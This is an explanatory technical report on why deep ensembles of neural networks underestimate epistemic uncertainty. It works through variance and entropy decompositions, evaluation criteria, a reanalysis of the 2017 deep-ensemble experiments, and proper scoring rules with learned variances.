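# Why deep ensembles underestimate epistemic uncertainty

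## How ensembles express uncertainty, and four ways to test it

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks, called members, that have the same architecture and training data. They differ only in their random initial weights and the random order in which they process the data. Averaging the members' outputs tends to give better predictions than a single network does. The members' disagreement on an input is used to measure epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. This measure is often too low, especially on inputs unlike the training data.

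Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed the method in its present form in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016; conference version 2017). They wanted an alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution over the weights and which engineers find slow and awkward to train. An ensemble needs almost no change to ordinary training code, its members can train in parallel, and five are usually enough.

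A decade later, other methods are usually compared with deep ensembles. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) calls them the "de facto gold standard" and cites independent benchmarks in which they beat approximate Bayesian methods on accuracy, reliability of predicted probabilities and detection of unfamiliar inputs. The usual explanation is that training from different starting weights leads to different solutions, while the less compute-intensive Bayesian approximations stay close to a single one. The survey cautions that an ensemble of five takes five times as much computation as one network, and that the advantage narrows once the individual networks are well calibrated. The benchmarks also only compare methods with each other, so an ensemble can beat all the others and still underestimate uncertainty.

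### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose someone moves to a new town and drives to work three times, in 26, 31 and 33 minutes. Tomorrow's journey will depend on traffic lights and slow lorries, so even a neighbour who has driven the route for twenty years could only give a range. This randomness, which remains even for someone who knows the true distribution of journey times, is called aleatoric uncertainty. The newcomer is also unsure of the distribution itself, because three trips give only a rough idea of the average and of how much the times vary. Uncertainty about the true conditional distribution (the distribution of outcomes for a given input) is called epistemic uncertainty, and more data or a better model could reduce it. The two terms come from risk analysis and reliability engineering, and *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) made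 them widely known among machine-learning researchers.

The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. The effect of rain counts as randomness for a driver who ignores the weather, but not for one who checks the forecast. Gillis and Trappenberg therefore describe the split as a modelling convention rather than a property of the data.

The word "reducible" also hides a difficulty, which *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) discusses. You can't tell from a single epistemic number whether you need more data of the same kind or different data. A hundred more trips in dry weather would settle the dry-weather average but teach the newcomer nothing about driving in snow. Much of the trouble with ensembles arises on inputs that, like snow in this example, the training data doesn't cover.

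### What the members' predictions add up to

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues treat the ensemble as a mixture in which every member has equal weight. If member $m$ assigns the distribution $p_m(y \mid x)$ to the outcome $y$ at input $x$, an ensemble of $M$ members predicts

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(y \mid x).$$

In regression, where the outcome is a number, each member outputs a mean prediction $\mu_m(x)$ and a noise variance $\sigma_m^2(x)$, the learned variance. The mixture is then a sum of $M$ bell curves, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replace, for convenience, with a single Gaussian of the same mean and variance. Writing $\bar\mu(x)$ for the average of the members' means, the variance splits exactly into two terms:

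$$\text{total predictive variance} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2(x) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \left(\mu_m(x)-\bar\mu(x)\right)^2.$$

The first term, the average learned variance, is the ensemble's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. The second term, the spread, is the variance of the members' mean predictions at one input. It is the usual ensemble estimate of epistemic uncertainty in regression.

Suppose three members predict how long the drive to work will take on an ordinary morning. Their means are 27, 30 and 33 minutes, and their learned variances are 14, 16 and 18. The average learned variance is 16, the spread of the means is (9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6, and the total is 22. The standard deviation is about 4.7 minutes, and a 90% interval runs from 22.3 to 37.7 minutes.

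The same three networks now predict the drive time on a morning with heavy snow, which the training data did not include. Their means are 29.8, 30.0 and 30.2 minutes, and each member has a learned variance of 4. The spread is 0.027, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about ten seconds, and the 90% interval runs from 26.7 to 33.3 minutes. The drive actually takes 45 minutes on average in such snow. All three members underestimate it by about 15 minutes, yet they agree almost perfectly. The formula could not have revealed this error because it compares the members only with one another, not with the actual drive time.

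Classification needs a different measure, since the outcome is a category. The standard choice is entropy, $-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$, which is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and 1 bit when two classes have half each. The entropy of the ensemble's averaged class probabilities is the predictive entropy, and it measures total uncertainty. It splits as follows:

$$\text{predictive entropy} = \text{average entropy of the members} + \text{mutual information}.$$

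Mutual information is the usual ensemble estimate of epistemic uncertainty in classification. It is zero when all members output the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. The table shows the probability of "edible" that each of three members assigns to a photograph of a mushroom, with "poisonous" as the only other class.

| Members' probabilities of "edible" | Averaged probability | Predictive entropy (bits) | Average entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
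|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.646 | 0.354 |
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 0.079 |
| 0.99, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.001 |

The top three rows have the same predictive entropy, so entropy alone cannot distinguish an ambiguous photograph from a disagreement between members. Mutual information can, but it is lower when the disagreeing members are unsure. In the row with 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, two members lean weakly towards opposite verdicts, and the mutual information is less than a quarter of its value for 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Gillis and Trappenberg report a related criticism by Wimmer and colleagues (2023), who showed that mutual information can understate epistemic uncertainty when members give diffuse but distinct predictions over several classes.

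If the mushroom in the bottom row is poisonous, the ensemble fails in the same way as in the snowy morning example. Its members all confidently make the same wrong prediction, so the estimates of total and epistemic uncertainty are both close to zero.

### Too small against what?

No one can look up the true epistemic uncertainty at an input and compare the spread with it. An ordinary dataset holds one outcome per input. If $f(x)$ is the true average outcome, the gap between outcome and prediction is

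$$y - \bar\mu(x) = \left(y - f(x)\right) + \left(f(x) - \bar\mu(x)\right),$$

that is, noise plus model error, and the data contain only the sum. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, come close to a direct check by using image collections in which many people labelled each picture. The distribution of the human labels then stands in for the true conditional distribution. Such collections are rare. Elsewhere, "too small" means too small against some substitute for the truth, and researchers use four of them: the coverage of actual errors, the variance of a Bayesian posterior, the variance over repeated training on fresh datasets, and the ranking of unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones.

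#### Coverage of actual errors

Coverage is the share of actual outcomes that fall inside a stated prediction interval. To measure it, a researcher computes an interval, such as a 90% interval, for every example in a test set and counts the outcomes that fall inside. Predictions are calibrated when their stated probabilities match long-run frequencies, so 90% intervals should contain close to 90% of outcomes, and likewise at other levels. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues ran this check at nine levels from 10% to 90%. For an ensemble without learned variances, the 80% intervals contained only 20% of the outcomes.

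Coverage uses real outcomes, but it tests the total predictive variance, and the spread is only one part of that. In the ordinary-morning example, the ensemble reported 16 for noise and 6 for epistemic uncertainty. If the correct values were 6 and 16, the total would still be 22 and the intervals would be just as wide. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021) make this objection in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* and add that a good score can hide errors that cancel across inputs. In their illustration, the noise varies across inputs, but the model's noise estimate is constant. The 68% intervals are too wide for some inputs and too narrow for others, yet they contain 65% of the outcomes overall, which looks nearly perfect.

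Testing the epistemic part alone means checking how often the true function $f(x)$ lies inside an interval drawn for it. This can't be done with real data, because $f$ is unknown, and even in a simulation where $f$ is known, a single dataset is not enough. Sluijterman and colleagues show why with a straight line through the origin, $f(x) = ax$. If the interval for the slope $a$ contains the true slope, the line lies inside its band at every input, and if not, it lies outside at every input except zero. A correct 95% procedure therefore scores either 100% or 0% on any one dataset, and its average score approaches 95% only over many datasets.

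#### The variance of a Bayesian posterior

A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the network's weights chosen before any data arrive, and updates it on the training data to a posterior. Every set of weights $\theta$ implies a mean prediction $f_\theta(x)$, and the variance of $f_\theta(x)$ over the posterior is the Bayesian counterpart of the spread. It has a clear meaning. Let $H(x)$ be the posterior average of $f_\theta(x)$, the best prediction under squared error. If $\theta$ were the truth, the avoidable part of the expected error would be $(H(x)-f_\theta(x))^2$, and averaging this over the posterior gives

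$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[(H(x)-f_\theta(x))^2\right] = \mathrm{Var}_\theta\left(f_\theta(x)\right).$$

So the posterior variance is the expected regret, where regret is the excess error over the best possible predictor. Paplhám and colleagues note that mutual information is the expected regret when error is measured by the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome.

An ensemble has no such guarantee. *Bayesian Neural Networks versus deep ensembles for uncertainty quantification in machine learning* (2025), which compares the two for models of atomic forces, calls the ensemble variance practical but heuristic. It is also hard to compare an ensemble's spread with the posterior variance, because no one can compute the exact posterior of a realistic network. The closest substitute is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally intensive sampling method, and Gillis and Trappenberg report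 that approximations requiring less computation often differ substantially from it. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also warn that priors chosen for convenience can produce unreasonable uncertainties, so a spread below the posterior variance is an underestimate only if one accepts the prior.

#### The variance over repeated training

A frequentist asks how much the prediction would change if someone collected the training set afresh from the same source and trained again. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) studies ensembles from this side. So do Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, who separate two sources of variation. Procedural variance comes from random initialisation and data order with the dataset fixed. Data variance comes from drawing a different training set. With $D$ for the dataset, $\gamma$ for the random choices in training and $\mu_{D,\gamma}(x)$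 for the resulting mean prediction,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\mu_{D,\gamma}(x)) = \mathbb{E}_D\left[\mathrm{Var}_\gamma(\mu_{D,\gamma}(x))\right] + \mathrm{Var}_D\left(\mathbb{E}_\gamma[\mu_{D,\gamma}(x)]\right).$$

All members of a deep ensemble share one dataset, so their spread can estimate only the procedural term. If that term is 6 and the data term is 10, the method should produce a spread of 6, which is 10 less than the total. The measurement requires a simulator or a dataset large enough to split into separate parts. It also can't detect a mistake that every retrained network shares. If they all made the same mistake on the snowy morning, the variance there would be zero.

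#### Ranking unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones

Many studies test only whether the uncertainty score is higher on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs from a different distribution than the training inputs. They usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen out-of-distribution input receives a higher score than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. A perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, and a random ranking gives 0.5.

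AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so an uncertainty estimate can get a perfect AUROC while being far too small. The table lists six drives to work, each with an average learned variance of 4, and the spread is the uncertainty score.

| Morning | Spread | 90% interval (minutes around the prediction) | Actual error (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.01 | ±3.3 | 1 |
| Ordinary | 0.02 | ±3.3 | 2 |
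| Ordinary | 0.03 | ±3.3 | 3 |
| Snow | 0.2 | ±3.4 | 7 |
| Snow | 0.3 | ±3.4 | 9 |
| Snow | 0.5 | ±3.5 | 12 |

Every snowy morning has a larger spread than every ordinary one, so the AUROC is 1. But the 90% intervals miss all three snowy journeys, so overall coverage is only 50%. Multiplying every spread by 100 would widen the intervals enough to include all six outcomes without changing the AUROC. Conversely, a model with the same spread everywhere could have correct coverage on average and an AUROC of 0.5.

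Paplhám and colleagues point out that the best possible score for detecting unfamiliar inputs is the input's density in the unfamiliar data divided by its density in the familiar data. This ratio does not depend on prediction error. A model can find an unfamiliar input easy to predict, and it can have learned badly in the region around a familiar one. When they compared fourteen methods on images with repeated human labels, the ranking changed with the test, and some methods near the top on one criterion were near the bottom on another.

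## The 2017 experiments: ensemble variance against actual errors

A common way to get an error bar from neural networks is to train several of them to minimise squared error and use the variance of their predictions as the uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues call this a heuristic and compare it with their own method in three regression experiments. Each network in the heuristic outputs a mean prediction but no variance, so the error bar comes only from the spread of the predictions. Researchers still build ensembles this way. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that replace slow computer-aided engineering simulations, evaluates an ensemble without a noise output and warns against automatically treating the spread as total predictive uncertainty or as a calibrated error interval.

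### The alternative recipe

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' own method begins with a different training objective. They train each network with a strictly proper scoring rule, which is a score whose expected value is best only when the stated distribution is the true one. For regression they use the negative log-likelihood (NLL), minus the log of the probability density that the model gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better. For a Gaussian prediction with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, it is

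$$\text{NLL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The network needs a second output to supply $\sigma^2$, the learned variance. Overstating the variance raises the first term, while understating it raises the second.

The next step, adversarial training, is optional. It adds copies of the training inputs, each shifted by 1% of the input's range in the direction that increases the loss. A conference reviewer of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' paper pointed out that this had little effect in the regression experiments.

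The last step is to form the ensemble, which has five networks by default. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried bagging, in which each network trains on its own random resample instead of the whole dataset, but it made the results worse. A standard resample contains only about 63% of the distinct training examples, so each network has less to learn from.

### Release years of songs

The coverage experiment uses *Year Prediction MSD* (Bertin-Mahieux, 2011), a public dataset that describes each of 515,345 songs by 90 numbers that summarise its timbre. The task is to predict each song's year of release, which ranges from 1922 to 2011. The first 463,715 songs are for training and the remaining 51,630 for testing. No artist appears in both parts, so a network can't score well on the test songs by recognising an artist's sound.

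Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained five small networks on squared error and computed Gaussian prediction intervals from the mean and variance of the five predictions. The 80% intervals contained only 20% of the outcomes, and the intervals at other levels were also too narrow. An ensemble of five networks with learned variances had coverage close to the stated levels. The two ensembles were almost equally accurate, with root mean squared errors (RMSE, a measure of typical error) of 8.92 and 8.89 years. The difference in coverage therefore came from the widths of the intervals.

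How much too narrow were they? The paper does not say, but simple arithmetic gives a rough answer if the errors are Gaussian and the spread is the same for every song. The central 80% of a Gaussian extends 1.2816 standard deviations to either side of the mean, and the central 20% extends only 0.2533. An interval that should have reached the first distance reached only the second, so the stated standard deviation was about

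$$\frac{0.2533}{1.2816} \approx 0.20$$

of the required one. The stated variance was the square of this, or about 4% of what it should have been. With an RMSE of 8.92 years, the ensemble gave a standard deviation of about 1.8 years and an 80% interval of roughly ±2.3 years, when it needed ±11.4.

Both assumptions are simplifications. If the intervals had exactly the right width for a quarter of the songs and no width for the others, coverage would still be 20%, but the average stated standard deviation would be 25% of the required one. If the errors followed a Laplace distribution, which produces more very small and very large errors than a Gaussian, the intervals would have been about seven times too narrow instead of five. One fifth is therefore a reasonable but rough estimate.

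### Log-likelihood on smaller datasets

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also compared NLL on a set of standard regression datasets, following the procedure in *Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Hernández-Lobato and Adams, 2015). This procedure averages the scores over 20 random splits into 90% training and 10% test data for most of the datasets, and over five splits for the larger protein dataset. All the networks have a single hidden layer of 50 or 100 units. The table shows the average NLL on seven of the datasets. NLL can be negative because a probability density can exceed 1.

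| Dataset | Five networks, squared error | Ten networks, squared error | One network, learned variance | Five networks, learned variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 17.28 | 10.61 | 2.55 | 2.41 |
| Concrete | 16.07 | 8.96 | 3.22 | 3.06 |
| Energy | 9.54 | 6.70 | 1.61 | 1.38 |
| Kin8nm | 2.12 | 0.11 | −1.11 | −1.20 |
| Naval propulsion | −5.68 | −5.85 | −5.65 | −5.63 |
| Power plant | 35.78 | 22.04 | 2.82 | 2.79 |
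| Protein | 40.98 | 25.73 | 2.87 | 2.83 |

On Boston housing, an ensemble of five networks with learned variances had an NLL 14.87 lower than an ensemble of five squared-error networks. Because NLL is a logarithm, the learned-variance ensemble gave the actual outcomes a density nearly three million times as high, on a geometric average. The squared-error networks had the lower RMSE on Boston housing (3.09 against 3.28), Concrete (5.73 against 6.03) and Energy (1.61 against 2.09). Their NLL was worse because their predicted variances were too small.

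One network with a learned variance beats ten squared-error networks on every dataset in the table except Naval propulsion, even though a single network has no spread. On Boston housing, the learned variance lowers the NLL from 17.28 to 2.55, and adding four more networks lowers it only to 2.41. The error bars on the last two scores are ±0.36 and ±0.25, so the benefit of the additional networks is small and uncertain. On Naval propulsion, the squared-error ensembles do slightly better than the others, as expected if the outcomes contain hardly any noise.

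An ensemble can improve the NLL without estimating epistemic uncertainty well. Averaging can improve the mean predictions and steady the learned variances, and the spread of the networks' predictions adds to the total predictive variance. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) separates these effects for networks that operate on graphs, such as molecules. It attributes the modest NLL gains almost entirely to better predictions, and finds that the epistemic part of the uncertainty is close to zero. That explanation fits the 2017 results less well, because going from one network to five barely changed the RMSE on most datasets. But the 2017 table doesn't separate the learned variances from the spread, so it can't show which of them produced the gain.

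Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used the same datasets to compare their method with two approximate Bayesian methods, Hernández-Lobato and Adams's probabilistic backpropagation and Monte Carlo dropout. Monte Carlo dropout repeats a single network's prediction many times, switching off random units each time. On Energy, the ensemble of five had a much lower NLL, at 1.38 against 2.04 for probabilistic backpropagation and 1.99 for dropout. On Concrete it was level with dropout, at 3.06 ± 0.18 against 3.04 ± 0.09. A reviewer of the paper asked whether the bold type in this comparison marked statistically significant differences. A lower NLL than another method's is not evidence that the spread has the right size.

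### Why ten networks score better than five

Doubling the number of squared-error networks lowered the NLL on Boston housing from 17.28 to 10.61, although the RMSE stayed almost the same (3.09 and 3.10). The average spread can't explain the drop either, since it hardly depends on the number of members. The likely explanation is that a variance estimated from five predictions is very noisy, and this noise raises the NLL because the NLL divides the squared error by the variance.

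Suppose a very large ensemble would have a variance of 1 at each of three inputs, but small ensembles give estimates of 0.25, 1 and 1.75. These estimates are correct on average, but their inverses are 4, 1 and 0.57, which average 1.86. If the squared error is the same at all three inputs, the total penalty is therefore 86% larger than it would be with the correct variance, and most of the penalty comes from the input where the members happened to agree.

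The size of the effect has a formula if the members' predictions at an input are independent draws from a Gaussian with variance $s^2$. Let $\hat{s}^2$ be the variance of $M$ such predictions, with $M$ as the divisor, as in the definition of the spread. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\hat{s}^2}\right] = \frac{M}{M-3}\cdot\frac{1}{s^2}.$$

Some software divides by $M-1$ instead, which makes the variance estimate unbiased and changes the factor to $(M-1)/(M-3)$. Siegert, Ferro and Stephenson (2014) derived this factor for weather and climate forecasts in *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score*. It applies only to ensembles of at least four members, because the expected value is not finite with fewer.

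For five members, the factor is 2.5 with divisor $M$ and 2 with divisor $M-1$; for ten, it is 1.43 and 1.29, respectively. Going from five to ten members should therefore shrink the squared-error term of the NLL by a factor of 1.75 or 1.56, depending on the divisor. In the published scores, the NLL fell by a factor of 1.63 on Boston housing, 1.79 on Concrete, 1.62 on Power plant and 1.59 on Protein. These ratios were calculated for this report and are not in the 2017 paper.

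These ratios are approximate because NLL also contains the logarithm of the variance. A fuller calculation includes this term and assumes that a very large ensemble would have the same spread at every input. It finds the spread that reproduces the published score for five networks, given their RMSE, and uses it to predict the score for ten. The two ends of each range in the table correspond to the two divisors.

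| Dataset | Published NLL, five networks | Predicted NLL, ten networks | Published NLL, ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 17.28 | 10.2–11.4 | 10.61 |
| Concrete | 16.07 | 9.8–10.8 | 8.96 |
| Energy | 9.54 | 5.7–6.3 | 6.70 |
| Power plant | 35.78 | 20.8–23.2 | 22.04 |
| Protein | 40.98 | 23.7–26.6 | 25.73 |

Three of the five published scores fall inside the predicted range. The scores for Concrete and Energy fall outside it by less than their error bars (±1.73 and ±2.39). Noise in the variance estimate is therefore enough to explain most of the improvement.

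Adding members can't make up the shortfall in variance, though. By the same calculation, an unlimited number of squared-error networks would still have an NLL of 7.5 to 9.0 on Boston housing, far above the 2.55 of one network with a learned variance. Noise in a small ensemble's variance raises the NLL so much here because it multiplies errors that are already large compared with the spread. The penalty is much smaller when the members and the outcome come from the same distribution. Siegert and colleagues found that a five-member ensemble then scores only a little over 0.5 worse than the distribution itself, and their formula gives about 0.15 for ten members.

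Using few ensemble members also reduces coverage. If the five members and the outcome were all draws from one Gaussian, an 80% interval computed as in the song experiment would contain about 65% of the outcomes. This effect explains less than half of the drop from 80% to 20%. Correcting for it raises the estimate of the stated standard deviation on the song data from 20% to about 24% of the required one.

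The noise also makes it harder to judge from NLL whether a spread is the right size. Siegert and colleagues show that when an ensemble has few members, the expected score is best if the members vary more than the outcomes do. Tuning the spread of a five-member ensemble to minimise NLL would therefore make it too wide, to compensate for the unreliable estimate. A learned variance reduces the problem because it adds to the spread at every input, so members that agree by chance no longer bring the total variance close to zero.

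### Does the shortfall concern epistemic uncertainty?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues conclude from the song data that the variance of squared-error networks "significantly underestimates the true predictive uncertainty". This is correct for total uncertainty, but the 20% coverage does not measure how much ensembles underestimate epistemic uncertainty.

The errors in the songs' predicted release years also contain noise. Two songs with identical timbre can come out in different years, so even the true conditional distribution would span a range of years. The squared-error ensemble has no term for this noise, so its intervals would contain too few outcomes even if its spread measured epistemic uncertainty perfectly.

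The song data are consistent with very different conclusions about how well the spread estimates epistemic uncertainty. The mean squared error was $8.92^2$, or about 79.6, and the stated variance, estimated from coverage, was about 3.1. The spread would be exactly right if noise accounted for 76.5 of the total and model error for 3.1, but ten times too small if noise accounted for 48.6 and model error for 31. Coverage would be 20% in both cases.

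Other results on the same songs narrow this down only slightly. Monte Carlo dropout reached an RMSE of 8.85 years, or a mean squared error of about 78.3. If the difference between the two test scores isn't due to chance, at least 1.2 of the ensemble's mean squared error of 79.6 was avoidable. The ensemble's spread of 3.1 is larger than this minimum, so the comparison doesn't show that the spread was too small. The true model error could still be far larger, because both methods used small networks and may have missed the same patterns.

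The experiments in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* suggest that randomness in training, which the spread captures, accounts for most of the variance over repeated training. If the same were true of the song data, the spread would be more than half of that variance, not a twenty-fifth of it. This comparison leaves out any error that all the retrained networks would share.

The test songs also come from the same collection as the training songs, though from different artists, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the spread behaves on unfamiliar inputs. An ensemble with learned variances can also divide its uncertainty wrongly between epistemic and aleatoric. In an early version of their paper, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues added a small sine wave to the middle of a smooth curve. Networks trained on squared error fitted the wave, but networks with learned variances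 treated it as noise and widened their error bars around it. If the wave is part of the true function, these wider error bars count a failure to learn as aleatoric uncertainty, however good their coverage is.

### A cubic curve beyond its data

Of the three regression experiments, only the toy example tests predictions far from the training data. Hernández-Lobato and Adams had introduced it two years earlier. It has 20 inputs, drawn at random between −4 and 4, and each outcome is

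$$y = x^3 + \varepsilon,$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ has a standard deviation of 3. The network has one hidden layer of 100 units. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues plot the true curve with bands of three standard deviations around four sets of predictions. These come from five squared-error networks, one network with a learned variance, the same with adversarial training, and an ensemble of five that combines everything. They judge the squared-error ensemble inferior to the networks with learned variances, and report that combining five networks helps most far from the data.

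Noise can't explain a large miss in this region, because three standard deviations of noise amount to only ±9 everywhere on the curve. At $x = 6$ the true curve is at 216, while a straight line that continues the curve's slope at $x = 4$ would reach only 160, an error of 56. A band that misses the curve by that much is too narrow because it leaves out epistemic uncertainty.

The plot is limited evidence. It shows a single draw of 20 points, with no coverage figure or NLL. A single dataset can't establish whether intervals for the true function have the right coverage, as Sluijterman and colleagues' straight-line example showed. The bands in the final panel also represent total predictive variance, so a reader can't tell how much of their width outside the range of the data comes from the spread among the members' predictions and how much from the learned variances.

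The 2017 figure compares the ensemble's bands only with the true curve, although a more exact comparison was available. Hernández-Lobato and Adams had fitted the same kind of network to the cubic data with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, drawing 30,000 samples from the posterior as a reference. The ensemble's variance could have been compared with the variance of those samples at every input, including those beyond the data.

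## Learning the variance with a proper scoring rule

A dataset contains outcomes but not their variances, so a network that predicts noise variance has no training targets for it. A strictly proper scoring rule lets the network learn aleatoric uncertainty without those targets, but no comparable loss exists for epistemic uncertainty.

### Scores that reward honest probabilities

A scoring rule assigns a number to a stated distribution and the outcome that followed. Let $L(q, y)$ be the score for stating $q$ when $y$ happens, with lower scores better, and let $p$ be the true distribution. The rule is proper if

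$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[L(q,y)] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[L(p,y)] \quad \text{for every } q,$$

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $q = p$. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use "proper" for the strict version.

A forecaster knows that the chance of rain is 70% but is tempted to announce 90% to sound more certain. The table gives the expected score of four announcements under three scoring rules. The log score is the NLL, computed from a probability instead of a density. The Brier score is the squared difference between the announced probability of rain and the outcome, coded as 1 for rain and 0 for dry. The third rule uses the absolute difference.

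| Announced chance of rain | Log score | Brier score | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.611 | 0.210 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.765 | 0.250 | 0.34 |
| 99% | 1.389 | 0.294 | 0.30 |

Under the log and Brier scores, the forecaster does best by announcing 70%. For the Brier score, a line of algebra shows that this holds for any true probability $p$ and announcement $q$:

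$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the announcement, and the second is zero only when the announcement is honest. For the log score, announcing $q$ instead of $p$ raises the expected loss by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which is positive unless they are equal. The absolute difference is not proper, because its expected value keeps falling as the announcement becomes more extreme, so the forecaster would do best to announce 100%.

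Engineers normally train classifiers with cross-entropy loss, which is the log score and therefore strictly proper. They usually train regression networks with squared error, which does not reward predicting the right variance. If $f$ is the true average outcome at an input and $\tau^2$ is the true noise variance, a prediction $\mu$ has expected squared error $\tau^2 + (f-\mu)^2$, which is smallest at $\mu = f$ whatever the noise variance. The best prediction is therefore 30 minutes for each of two roads that take 30 minutes on average, even if journey times have a standard deviation of one minute on the first road and ten on the second. Squared error works for the chance of rain because, with only two outcomes, that probability fixes the whole distribution, whereas the mean journey time does not determine the variance.

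### What the learned variance converges to

Nix and Weigend proposed a network with two outputs, a mean and a variance, in 1994, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues adopted it. The second output passes through the softplus function, $\log(1+e^z)$, which keeps it positive, and the loss is the Gaussian NLL from the song experiment. Averaged over the outcomes at one input, that loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{NLL}] = \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{\tau^2 + (f-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

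Holding $\mu$ fixed and setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma^2$ to zero gives

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{\tau^2 + (f-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^4} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \sigma^2 = \tau^2 + (f-\mu)^2.$$

The best learned variance is therefore the true noise variance plus the squared error of the predicted mean. If the network finds the true mean, the learned variance equals the noise variance. In practice, a network often misses the true mean because it is too small, regularisation makes its predictions too smooth, or training stops early.

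Suppose trips starting at 8:15 take 40 minutes on average, with a noise variance of 9. Three networks are too smooth to follow the short peak of the rush hour and predict 34, 35 and 36 minutes. Their best learned variances are 9 + 36 = 45, 9 + 25 = 34 and 9 + 16 = 25. The average learned variance is 34.7, the spread is 0.7 and the total is 35.3. The averaged prediction is 35 minutes, and its expected squared error is 9 + 25 = 34, so the total is almost exactly right. The 90% interval runs from 25.2 to 44.8 minutes and contains about 94% of such trips if the noise is Gaussian.

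The ensemble would pass a coverage test, but it splits the uncertainty badly between epistemic and aleatoric. The model error of the averaged prediction is 25, and the spread is less than 3% of that. The ensemble's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is nearly four times the true noise. Someone who trusted this estimate would conclude that rush-hour journeys are unpredictable, when a more flexible network could remove most of the error.

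The total slightly exceeds the expected squared error because it counts the members' disagreement twice. Each member's learned variance already includes that member's own error, and averaging over members gives

$$\text{total predictive variance} = \tau^2 + (f-\bar\mu)^2 + 2 \times \text{spread}.$$

So when every learned variance is optimal, the ensemble overstates total uncertainty, even though its spread may be much smaller than the model error.

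Classifiers can make the same mistake. If a network cannot tell apart two equally common species of mushroom, one always edible and the other always poisonous, its best output for both is 0.5. This output has an entropy of one bit, although edibility is not random within either species. If all members confuse the two, the mutual information is zero.

Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, demonstrated the effect with a target that had no noise at all:

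$$y = x + \sin(4x) + \sin(13x).$$

They drew 5,000 training points between −1 and 2 and trained networks of three sizes. The largest, with three layers of 64 units, could fit the curve, but the two smaller networks, each with a single hidden layer, fitted only parts of it. Where the smaller networks failed, their learned variance rose with their errors, although the correct noise variance was zero everywhere. The variance across an ensemble did not indicate the errors, and neither did Monte Carlo dropout or ensembles with prior functions (fixed random functions added to each member). Jiménez and colleagues found the same misattribution of model error to noise in a simulated deep ensemble with a known noise level.

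The wrong label does no harm for some purposes. Abbas and colleagues studied when a reinforcement-learning agent should trust its own model of the environment, using Acrobot, a simulated gymnast on a high bar whose motion small networks could not predict well. When the agent relied less on predictions with high learned variance, it learned faster than an agent with no model, even with only four hidden units in its model. When it used ensemble variance instead, it did about as well early in training, but its performance later collapsed. In an ensemble of 20 such networks, the correlation between ensemble variance and actual error weakened during training, while the correlation for learned variance grew. The sum of the two variances correlated best with error throughout. The agent only needed to know how wrong a prediction was likely to be. A researcher deciding whether to collect more data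 or build a larger network also needs to know why it is wrong, and the learned variance mixes the two causes.

### Where the variance output fails

Strict propriety concerns the average score, and the training loss averages only over the training inputs. On inputs that never occur in training, the network could output any variance without changing the loss. In the snowy-morning example, each member's training loss would have been the same if it had output a learned variance of 400 instead of 4. The derivation above shows why learned variances can account for the model's errors during rush hour, where there are many training trips, but it gives no reason to expect this in the snow.

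Even on familiar inputs, the average over outcomes is an idealisation. A single outcome per input is enough to estimate a variance only if similar inputs have similar outcome distributions, and a network flexible enough to treat every input separately can fail to use that similarity. If its mean passes exactly through a training outcome, the squared error there is zero and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2)$, which falls without limit as $\sigma^2$ approaches zero. The learned variance then collapses at the training points, however noisy the outcomes are.

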